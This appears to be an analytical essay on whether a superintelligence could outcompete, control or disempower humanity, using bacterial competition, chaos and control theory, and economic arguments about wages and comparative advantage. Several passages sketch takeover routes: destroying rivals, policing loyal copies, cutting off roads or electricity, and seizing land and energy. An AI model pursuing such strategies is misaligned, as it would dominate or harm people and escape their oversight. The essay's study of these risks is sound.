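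The researchers grew all three strains together on plates of jelly. Every day they pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which moved some of the bacteria across in the same pattern. Patches of each strain chased one another around the plate, and after a week, or about 66 generations, all three were still common. In a shaken flask, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. To check that the liquid wasn't responsible, the researchers mixed the bacteria on some plates by pressing each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles. The result was much the same as in the flask.

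The resistant strain won in the flask, although it was neither the deadliest nor the fastest-growing. The poisoners killed the sensitive bacteria, the only strain that could hold back the resistant one, which then outgrew the poisoners. An AI that destroyed its most dangerous rival could similarly let a third party win, though a planner would be more likely than a bacterium to foresee this.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, studied a model in which the competitors can move. All three types survive when movement is limited, but only one survives above a critical level of mobility. The internet has made much of the human world more like the well-mixed flask, since a program in Oslo can compete for work in Nairobi within a second. But anyone who wants to take over farms, mines and police stations still has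 to reach them physically.

Being first can also matter more than being better. *Survival of the first rather than the fittest* describes experiments with two strains of the bacterium *Shewanella*, one of which grew about twice as fast as the other. The fast strain quickly took over in liquid, but on the surface of an electrode, whichever strain settled first had the advantage. Humans got to most of the world's land, offices and power stations first, which gives them a similar advantage if an AI has to displace them. The advantage is much smaller if the AI can do without those places or persuade people to hand them over.

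### A winner that feeds its rival

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began one of the longest-running experiments in biology, with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move about 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) tracked the populations by sequencing their DNA every 500 generations. According to *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, separate lineages in some populations lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations, which would take humans about 250,000 years. They coexisted even though a mixed flask with one kind of food and the same routine every day seems ideal for competitive exclusion.

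*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happened in one population. One lineage grows about 20% faster on glucose by burning it incompletely, which releases acetate, the main ingredient of vinegar. When the glucose runs out, both lineages have to reorganise their chemistry to live on the acetate. The slower lineage switches sooner, so it gets more. If the fast lineage becomes more common, it leaves more acetate, which helps the slower lineage recover.

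Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the two lineages at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and all the mixtures converged on a stable balance. When they added plenty of acetate, the slow lineage no longer needed the acetate released by the fast one and eliminated its competitor. When they replaced the glucose with glycerol, on which neither lineage releases acetate, coexistence also broke down. In their simulations, adding a third strain always led to the loss of one of the three.

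So even in a flask with one nutrient, the winning lineage can create a second niche as it grows. People might find similar niches in an economy run by AI, for instance by doing work that the AI creates but chooses not to do. But the bacteria share the food because their chemistry limits them. The fast lineage can't decide to stop leaking acetate, whereas a company that notices it is throwing away something valuable usually finds a way to sell it.

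The two competing lineages also descend from a single strain that started out alone in its flask. Copies of an AI could likewise become competitors if they learned different things in different jobs. Unlike bacteria, an AI that wanted to prevent this could copy itself exactly, compare its copies with the original, and delete any that had changed.

### Viruses that attack the leader

According to *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?*, several mechanisms probably work together to keep microbes diverse in nature. In one, which biologists call "kill the winner", viruses hold back the most successful bacteria because they spread most easily when their hosts are common and the next host is nearby.

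*Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems* (Maslov and Sneppen, 2017) describes a model in which each species multiplies until it is numerous enough for a virus to spread through it, and then its population collapses. The collapse frees food for the other species, though the slowest-growing ones still die out.

*Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* describes a shipboard test of the idea, in which researchers diluted seawater to thin out the viruses and the tiny predators that eat bacteria. With fewer of both, the number of kinds of bacteria fell, and the most common kinds became more dominant. The bacteria that grew fastest when left alone tended to be the ones that viruses and predators killed most.

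Viruses don't reliably preserve the balance between strains, however. *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems* (Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen, 2022) simulated viruses that could infect more than one strain and found that they occasionally eliminated even the fastest-growing one.

A million copies of one AI model would be exposed in a similar way, because a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool them all. Criminals already write most malicious software for the most widely used systems. But an AI, unlike a bacterium, could anticipate an attack. It could search for its own weaknesses before its enemies did, or run several different models so that no single attack would stop them all.

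### Changing a planet without steering it

Microbes have transformed the whole Earth at least once. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and water, developed a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes used up the oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air.

Oxygen damages cells that have no defences against it, and until then most life had needed none. Many microbes probably died, although such small organisms leave few fossils to confirm this. Others survived in airless places such as mud, where their descendants still live. The oxygen may also have destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, helping to cause an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria. Much later, oxygen made large animals possible, including some that eat cyanobacteria.

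It is hard to think of a species that has changed the planet more than cyanobacteria, but they controlled none of that change. They couldn't choose how much oxygen the air would hold or what would evolve to breathe it. Some of their relatives ended up inside larger cells and evolved into chloroplasts, the green parts of plant cells. Chloroplasts can't live on their own.

Unlike cyanobacteria, a superintelligence could set goals, and it might steer events toward them much better than people do. But it could also change the world enormously without achieving those goals. Its failure would not help the people affected, just as the cyanobacteria's lack of a plan did not help the microbes they poisoned.

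### The parable of the cancerous cell

A parable posted online uses microbes to argue that superintelligence need not win. It takes place in a biofilm, a slimy community of bacteria, long before there were animals. Food is running short, and some of the cells warn that one of them could turn itself into a "super-cell" that ignored the usual limits on growth, never aged and ate everyone else. Other cells reply that no single cell can be better than all the specialists together, or that super-cells would trade with them. The pessimists answer that a horde of super-cells would have no need to trade, and that any group of cells that refused to create a super-cell would lose to a group that created one.

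The super-cell stands for both cancer and superintelligence. The author argues that cells took over the Earth by joining together into bodies, not by becoming super-cells. Bodies can detect and destroy most cells that start to multiply out of control. Humans, each made of trillions of ordinary cells, flew to the Moon. The author concludes that people should get better at working together instead of building something they would surely fail to control.

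The parable rightly compares a superintelligence with a civilisation rather than with one person, and it shows that a part can be far better at multiplying than its neighbours and still lose to an organised whole. But cancer still kills about ten million people a year. Bodies also acquired their defences through selection among a great many animals over hundreds of millions of years, as those with poor defences died early and left fewer young. Humanity has only one civilisation, so its defences can't improve in this way.

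Most cancers die with their victims, so they can't improve from one victim to the next. But some cancers are contagious. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite one another, and it has killed most of the wild population since the 1990s. A cancer that dogs catch by mating has outlived its first host by thousands of years. These cancers spread without any planning. A tumour that could plan might keep its host alive for as long as the host was useful, then move to another.

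Even the parable's lesson about cooperation may favour AI. The cells in a body cooperate largely because they have nearly identical genes, so a liver cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms by dying for the others. A million copies of one model, all with the same aims, would resemble those cells more closely than eight billion people do.

### One flask or many niches?

A world with superintelligence would be like the chemostat to the extent that everyone needed the same scarce thing and competed with everyone else for it. The most obvious case is work, where the counterpart of R* is the lowest wage that covers a worker's upkeep. If an AI could do an accountant's job for a dollar's worth of computing a day, competition could push the pay for that job far below what an accountant needs to live on, even if nobody wished accountants harm. Unlike a starving bacterium, an accountant who loses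 her livelihood this way may have savings, a pension or a vote for a government that taxes the AI's owners, and she would starve only if those protections failed too.

In other ways the world has many niches. People may accept some things, such as friendship, only from other people, and an AI has no use for most of what people eat. Laws can also create niches by reserving jobs such as judge or juror for humans. On present evidence, near-exclusion is likely in some markets and lasting coexistence in other parts of life.

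But a planning agent can change the conditions that make coexistence possible. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* responds to Bostrom's fable, in which sparrows look for a baby owl to raise as their servant, by pointing to the many peaceful arrangements in nature. Sparrows coexist with owls, though, partly because owls can't cut down the hedges where sparrows hide. An agent that understood why its rivals survived could remove those reasons one at a time. It could connect places that distance had kept apart, use up its own leftovers and guard against whatever attacked it.

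Farmers have done something like this. In the early 19th century, tallgrass prairie with hundreds of kinds of plants covered most of what is now Iowa. Settlers ploughed it up, drained the wet patches, where different plants grew than on dry ground, and later added fertiliser and weedkiller. Today less than 0.1% of the prairie is left, and maize and soya cover most of the state. Maize, which can hardly survive without people, spread because they rebuilt the prairie to suit it, not because it was the strongest plant there.

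Growing so much maize made the crop vulnerable, much as success makes bacteria vulnerable. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, because most of the plants shared a genetic trait that made them susceptible. But seed companies stopped selling maize with that trait within a couple of years, and maize remained a dominant crop. Even so, farmers never controlled everything in their fields. A spoonful of Iowa soil still contains thousands of kinds of bacteria, most of which no farmer has ever tried to remove.

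## What would stay beyond the control of any intelligence?

No farmer has tried to control every bacterium in a field, so we can't learn from farming whether anybody could. Physics and engineering are more helpful, because some of their limits apply to every agent, however intelligent. One such limit is chaos. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even an excellent measurement soon becomes useless for prediction. Chaos is the usual objection today to an idea from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could work out the entire future because it knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object.

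### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger demonstrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three discs, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball never loses speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose that two balls approach a disc on parallel paths x cm apart. They strike it at slightly different points, where the curved surface faces directions that differ by at least x/2 radians. The bounce doubles this angle to at least x radians. Over the 5 cm to the next disc, the balls drift at least 5x cm apart, so each bounce multiplies any error by at least five.

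Twelve bounces multiply the gap between two balls by 5¹², or about 244 million, so a gap the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disc's radius but less than its full width, so one ball could be heading for the middle of a disc while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom.

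The exact number is doubtful. For something as heavy as an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. But this would add only ten bounces:

| Error at launch | Bounce at which it exceeds a disc's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2nd |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4th |
| 1 micrometre | 7th |
| Width of an atom | 12th |
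| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22nd |

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world. They accept that a superintelligence could far surpass people at many tasks, and that it could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in March, even if it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular day. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change chaotically.

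Their best-known example is the weather, which they think nobody can usefully simulate more than about ten days ahead. Recent work makes it less clear where this limit lies. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions that would have given an AI weather model the best forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020. These conditions cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But Vonich and Hakim could find them only because they already knew what the weather had done. In a second model the same conditions cut the error by 21% at best, so part of the improvement came from making up for the first model's faults.

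*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI weather models do so well. The data they learn from leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time gives them for only 2.0 days. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but today's models learn from about 40 years. An agent may therefore be able to predict where a storm will go without tracking every gust, so a proof that the gusts are unpredictable doesn't settle whether the storm's path is.

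### Steering without forecasting

A more basic objection to using pinball as a limit on power is that Heninger's player only watches the ball after launching it. An agent that could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce could keep it in play indefinitely without ever knowing where it would be 12 bounces later. If the agent measured the ball's path to within 0.1 mm each time, the error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disc, where the agent would measure and correct again.

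Engineers already control chaotic systems in this way. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes a method that Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published in 1990. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular, repeating motions that it can't sustain by itself. The controller waits until the system comes near the target motion, then holds it there with tiny nudges. Experimenters have used the method to steady a laser, an electrical circuit, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies the same idea to keeping a spacecraft in orbit. The sensitivity that makes these systems hard to predict also lets small pushes steer them. Producing a motion the system doesn't already have takes a harder push.

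Good pinball players mostly avoid the chaos. AI Impacts acknowledges that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A player who didn't care about the rules could also drag the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the score.

### How much must a controller measure?

Correcting errors requires information, and the data-rate theorem from control engineering gives the minimum. If a system's errors grow by a factor a at each step, a controller needs more than log₂(a) bits of measurement per step to keep them from growing without limit. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The pinball's errors grow fivefold at each bounce, so its controller needs more than 2.3 bits per bounce.

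To see why, suppose that the controller knows the ball's position to within a range of width w. A sensor divides this range into equal parts and reports which part the ball is in. With four parts, the uncertainty shrinks to w/4, and then the next bounce multiplies it by five, to 5w/4. The uncertainty therefore grows by a quarter with each bounce, however clever the controller is. With five parts, it stays the same, so every new disturbance adds to it permanently. With six, it shrinks by a sixth with each bounce. If random bumps then add 0.1 mm of uncertainty per bounce, the total settles at 0.6 mm.

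Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that six possible messages are enough when a is 5, even if bumps can be arbitrarily large. After a very large bump, their controller stops steering and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again. Their theorem sets no limit on how hard the controller can push, but a real controller may be too weak.

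When a system has several unstable parts, the amounts of information needed to control each one add up, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Controlling a thousand separate pinballs would take at least 2,300 bits per bounce.

Touchette and Lloyd prove a more general result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of disorder beyond what it could have removed blindly. Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off. If your only button toggles it, you need one bit of information, whether it is on, to be sure of turning it off. If you have a separate "off" button, you don't need any information. A controller can therefore do without measurement if it has an action that leads to the same result from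 any starting point.

### Enough responses for every disturbance

A controller also needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in animals and machines, called this the law of requisite variety. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) states that, under this law, the variety of outcomes can't be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the controller's responses.

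Suppose somebody spins the hour hand of a clock to any of the 12 hours, and you may turn it back by zero, one or two hours. You can always bring it to 12, 3, 6 or 9, but you can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than four, because 12 ÷ 3 = 4. A superintelligence with the same three moves would do no better, even if it saw the hand perfectly. To bring the hand to 12 every time, it would need 12 different moves.

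*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) restates the law in bits, so the division becomes subtraction. The spin adds 3.6 bits of uncertainty and the three moves can remove 1.6, which leaves 2 bits, or four positions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies Ashby's ideas to AI agents, adds that a controller with a perfect strategy and strong enough actuators will still fail if its information channel is too narrow.

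Total control would take more than intelligence. An agent would also need sensors to notice every disturbance, machinery to respond to each one, and enough bandwidth to connect them, everywhere at once. Suppose it wanted to determine the path of every molecule in a litre of air. There are about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each colliding several billion times a second, and each collision magnifies any error in the path. Even at one bit per collision, the agent would have to gather around 10³² bits a second, whereas the whole internet carries roughly 10¹⁵.

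Hardly anyone would want that kind of control, though. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable with a single thermometer, because comfort depends on the average motion of the air molecules, not on where each one goes.

### Where is there room to do better than people?

Headroom is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares the headroom in three games. Noughts and crosses has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, since computers beat the best human players. Planning a pinball shot many bounces ahead has little, because no intelligence could do it well.

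If the skills that bring power were mostly like noughts and crosses or long pinball shots, a superintelligence would have only a small advantage over people. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that detailed prediction helps less with long-term planning, so an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

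AI Impacts points out that leaders may also need charisma, which would explain the Swedish scores even if intelligence helped a great deal. It adds that intelligence still helps in an unpredictable world, because good rules of thumb are hard to find. It thinks people with specialised AI tools probably could not compete effectively with a superintelligence.

Limits on prediction do not always prevent winning. Against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, no guessing strategy wins more often than it loses. But engineers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every time. Its high-speed camera detects which shape the person's hand is starting to make, and the robot makes the winning shape at almost the same moment. In a contest with people, an AI only has to be better than they are, which may be possible well below the physical limit.

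### Signals take time

Some delays would remain however fast an AI could think, because no signal travels faster than light. A message through optical fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return.

Errors grow in the time it takes a controller's correction to arrive. Suppose the pinball bounces ten times a second and a distant controller can measure it to within 0.1 mm. If the controller is on the far side of the Earth, two bounces pass before its correction arrives, and the error grows to 2.5 mm, which is still tolerable. If it is on the Moon, 26 bounces pass, and even a measurement accurate to 10⁻¹⁷ metres would be useless by then. A simple circuit beside the table would do better than a superintelligence on the Moon. Kostina and colleagues extend their theorem to systems with a constant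 delay, but it guarantees only that the average error stays finite, and a finite error can still be larger than the table.

Delays would be more awkward for a fast thinker. At 10,000 times human speed, the rate MIRI imagines, 0.2 seconds would feel like more than half an hour, and an exchange with Mars, which can take 45 minutes, would feel like ten months. An AI spread over such distances would have to let its remote parts make many decisions themselves, as London did with its officials in Calcutta when letters took months to arrive.

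### Could a superintelligence rely on its own copies?

An AI that deleted every changed copy of itself would have no copies that could learn. To let them learn, it would have to tell which changes affect their loyalty, which is much harder than detecting a change. An AI that designed a cleverer successor would face the same problem controlling that successor as people face controlling the AI, and the theorem that no method can check every program for harm would apply to the AI too.

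Suppose that an AI has a million copies, that one in a thousand develops aims of its own each year, and that inspections catch 99% of those. Ten escape notice. If each of them recruits an average of half a copy before being caught, and each recruit does the same, the total will reach only about 20 disloyal copies. If the average is two, the tenth round of recruitment alone will add more than 10,000. The AI can therefore tolerate some disloyalty if it catches disloyal copies faster than they spread.

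The systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that in the long run no AI could keep its own parts under control, an argument Remmelt Ellen sets out in *The Control Problem* (2023). To control its effects on the world, a machine has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its goals, and make corrections. Each step is imperfect, because sensors miss things, models leave things out, chaos makes simulations unreliable, and corrections arrive late. The machine can't track all the effects of even its own components.

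Some components will have effects that the AI misses and that happen to help those components last longer or multiply, so they will become more common. Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence. Over time, machinery would change the Earth to suit its own needs, which are very different from people's. For example, making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years to wipe out life across the planet, and the AI's original goals would not prevent it.

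According to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), this depends on the premise that holding off these evolutionary pressures takes more control than any system could have. Critics in the discussion below it accept that some errors are inevitable but see no reason why they must build up. Engineers run very complicated systems with few failures by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and a superintelligence should be better at this than they are. One critic says the argument assumes an incompetent superintelligence that puts too little effort into looking for the problem.

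Defenders reply that backups work well in aircraft partly because aircraft software doesn't change constantly, as a learning system's would. More components also mean more interactions to watch. They cite Boeing, which had inspectors, regulators and the lessons of two crashes, and still built an airliner that lost a door panel in flight.

Another critic, Tamsin Leake, thinks an AI with the right goals could design a successor with enough error correction that its copies would practically never become corrupted. That successor could then decide what happened to the world instead of leaving it to selection.

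Nobody has settled the dispute with a proof. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a project proposal from Landry's collaborators, says that no theorem yet derives uncontainability from realistic premises. It includes researcher Anders Sandberg's suggestion for a simplified model that might make such a theorem possible. The *Limits to Control Workshop* invited Sandberg, Landry and Yampolskiy to work on such questions in June 2025.

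For now, the critics have the better case about extinction. By the data-rate theorem, a controller has to keep up only with errors that grow, so a machine can stay under control despite countless untracked effects, as long as those effects fade. Harm to people would also show up in their health, which an AI that cared about them could monitor. Ellen objects that too many conditions matter for any machine to watch them all, but 500 years leaves plenty of time to notice people getting ill. Landry and Ellen are more convincing about total control, since it is hard to see how a system of any size could determine everything its own parts do.

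### Which limits would protect people?

To rule humans, an AI would not need to control molecules, or even to follow a pinball for 12 bounces. Keeping track of people takes little information. Recording the locations of all eight billion once a minute, to within ten metres, would take about 5.5 billion bits a second, which a single optical fibre can carry. Continuous audio of everyone, at the quality of a phone call, would take less than a tenth of the internet's traffic. Most people's phones could already collect both their location and the audio.

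People are harder to predict. AI Impacts notes that chaos typically makes networks of neurons unpredictable in less than a second, so a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original wherever such chaos matters. It therefore dismisses stories in which an AI says one sentence to its guard and starts a long, precisely planned chain of events that ends in human extinction. It also suspects that people are harder to manipulate than many writers assume.

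This rules out plans that depend on exactly what someone will say next month. It gives less protection against an AI that can keep talking to the person. A con artist can watch his victim's reaction and change his story, so he doesn't need to simulate her neurons.

Ashby's law is a more serious obstacle to anyone who wants people to do useful work. Workers can resist in many ways, and a ruler needs a response to each, which is one reason ruling people takes more resources than defeating them. Large amounts of computing power would help an AI find those responses but not carry them out.

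However, some actions work like the lamp's "off" button. A locked door stops a prisoner whatever he is planning. A ruler can close roads, ban meetings or cut off electricity without knowing who would have used them. Killing people takes even less knowledge of what they would have done. An AI trying only to get people out of its way would therefore need far less information, and far fewer kinds of response, than one trying to direct their lives.

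## Could humans lose their say even if nothing controls everything?

People could lose almost everything they care about to an AI that controls only a small part of the world, or to many AIs that nobody controls. Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power and won't care whether humans flourish, and examines what people would then lose and how.

As his cancer cure example showed, one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. To make a sound argument that people would lose power, one therefore has to say which power they would lose and why an AI's gain would take it from them.

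### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination means that an AI has illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to make good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People can suffer one of these without the others. A rich man's slave may eat well and have friends, but his owner still dominates him. Farmers may lose their livelihoods when a dam upstream dries up their river, although nobody gives them orders. The people of Liechtenstein live very well and have almost no influence on world history. If all of humanity lived like that while AI systems made the large decisions, people would be disenfranchised but comfortable.

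Some philosophers think that domination requires only the ability to interfere with people at will, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Bales thinks that, by this standard, AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces would plausibly dominate people even if they never gave an order. He focuses on the harder question of whether they would use this power.

### Strong enough to rule, weak enough to bother

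An AI might want to rule people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. A weak AI couldn't manage this, and a very strong one might not need to. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range in between, where an AI is strong enough to rule people and still has something to gain or fear from them.

If AI improves gradually, some system will probably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any AI able to subdue humanity might already have better workers than humans. An AI might also pass through it in a few years and then lose interest in ruling anyone.

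Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by paying people than by forcing them. Countries often buy from their neighbours instead of invading them, because wars are expensive and the attacker may lose. An AI that used force would also face resistance. Trade can also make peace more valuable to both sides. But Bales cites a study that found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many other countries makes it more likely, because each partner becomes easier to replace. Similarly, an AI that could buy what it needed from anyone would lose little by attacking one supplier.

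An AI also wouldn't have to ruin people's lives to protect itself from them. It might need to keep only a few dangerous technologies out of human hands. Governments already stop their citizens from owning plutonium, and hardly anyone minds.

### How much would an AI want?

Whether an AI stopped there would depend largely on how broad its goals were. Bales compares two systems for trading shares. One has to advise within the next minute on whether to make a particular trade, and a planet's resources wouldn't help it do that. The other has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, so more resources would always be useful to it. The second system would have reason to get as much work out of people as it could and to treat even slight interference as a threat.

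It would also have a reason to take what people live on. This danger doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI can want land and energy without wanting anything from the people who use them. Bales quotes an extreme version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales replies that nobody has shown AI systems will want things to that extent.

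If AI systems had modest goals, the worst outcomes would be less likely but still possible. A great many such systems could together use up what people need, just as a swarm of locusts can strip a field though each one eats very little. If seizing control were easy enough, a group of them might agree to do it together and share what they gained.

In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems leave people most of the Earth's resources and take the rest of the Milky Way. They might do this because they care slightly about us, or because people have weapons so destructive that the Earth isn't worth fighting over. People could still build a flourishing society, but they would have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards. Bales leaves open how bad this would be. If the AIs mattered morally and greatly outnumbered us, it might be fair for them to have the larger say once they existed, though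 that would be no reason to create them.

Bales accepts that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out to be as powerful and ambitious as Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume, but he has doubts about the assumptions behind it. One of the more ordinary assumptions he lists, that people will voluntarily hand a lot of power to AI, looks more plausible now than when he wrote in 2024, because OpenAI's researchers already leave much of their work to agents. We can't infer much from this about how ambitious a future system would be.

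### Could we trade with something that much cleverer?

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. It responds to people who think a superintelligence would have no use for us, and who sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase other insects off crops, or check inside walls for smoke. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

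We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, and an ant may be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. If we could tell them "leave the house and we won't poison you", both sides would gain. An AI could make people this kind of offer, so Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails at the most important point. She accepts that AI will probably do everything better than people eventually, but argues that even someone with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way.

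One reader supported her argument with the example of monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for food. Another pointed out that slave owners did not trade with their slaves. This is a serious objection because slave owners could talk to their slaves, and the stronger side can use a shared language to give orders as well as to make offers.

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, objected that human bodies are the best equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept us only because we were useful would eventually phase us out. He doubts that AI will ever be in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, strong enough to take control but too weak to gain from replacing us. If he is right, people needn't fear a long servitude, but a hostile AI would have no practical reason to keep them alive.

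### A hamburger, a cat video and 10,000 joules

A more hopeful argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with two goods:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

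To make one video, the AI has to give up four hamburgers, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the person trades her videos for the AI's hamburgers at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. Suppose the rate is two. The person uses 10,000 joules to make a video and gets two hamburgers for it, instead of the one she could have made with that energy. The AI uses 10 joules to make the two hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make.

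This works as long as nobody else can use the person's energy. But suppose that she and the AI draw on the same supply. With her 10,000 joules, the AI could make 2,000 hamburgers, whereas she can never earn more than four by making a video. What happens to her now depends on who owns the energy:

- If she has to buy it, the AI can easily outbid her, and she can't afford to work.
- If she owns it, she should stop making videos and sell it. Several AIs bidding against each other might offer her nearly 2,000 hamburgers, though a single AI with no competitors might offer five.
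- If the AI can take it without paying, she gets nothing.

Her comparative advantage in cat videos is the same in all three cases. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the general point that anyone who can force people to work, or take what those people have, doesn't need to trade with them.

Land could become a shared input of this kind. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size averages roughly 20 kilowatts over day and night, enough to run a dozen or more of today's AI chips. If those chips earned more, after covering their cost, than the person who ate the crops could pay for them, an open market would tend to move the land from growing food to powering chips. AI companies could use deserts and rooftops first, so this is not an immediate danger.

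The best argument for optimism is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), an update of a 2024 essay. Smith imagines that some amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. It makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and let the doctor see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. In a very rich society, the doctor might also earn far more than doctors do now.

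But this requires something to limit the amount of AI without limiting people. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy would limit people too. Smith recognises this and thinks the real economic danger is that AI will use up the land and energy people need, so he supports laws to limit how much of each data centres can take.

Even when comparative advantage guarantees someone a job, the job may not pay enough to live on. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, the principle shows who should do which task, not what anyone will earn. Everyone in Africa today has a comparative advantage in something, yet about a fifth of them are undernourished. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the number of horses in Europe has fallen by 90% since 1890.

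Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard economic model in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by n while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c measures how much output depends on land. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage.

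Technology would only have to become twice as productive to make up for this, and for a time it might do much better. But it can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, wages could fall until they barely covered a worker's upkeep. When all workers were human, starvation set a floor under wages, because it reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. If AIs can do the same work on less energy than a person needs, that floor disappears. Epoch AI guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive by 2045, and a two in three chance that they will by 2125.

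*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less bleak result with a different model. In that model, humans may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, and wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work. A person might earn a lot while it takes a warehouse of chips to replace her, but very little once a single chip can do her job.

People can also live on income other than wages, such as returns on investments. For this reason, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off. They hope to automate work through their company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in this being true. But their reasoning matches the hamburger example, in which the person who owned her energy did very well. She needed to have some property to begin with, though, and the AI had to respect her ownership.

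### Why would it leave us any sunlight?

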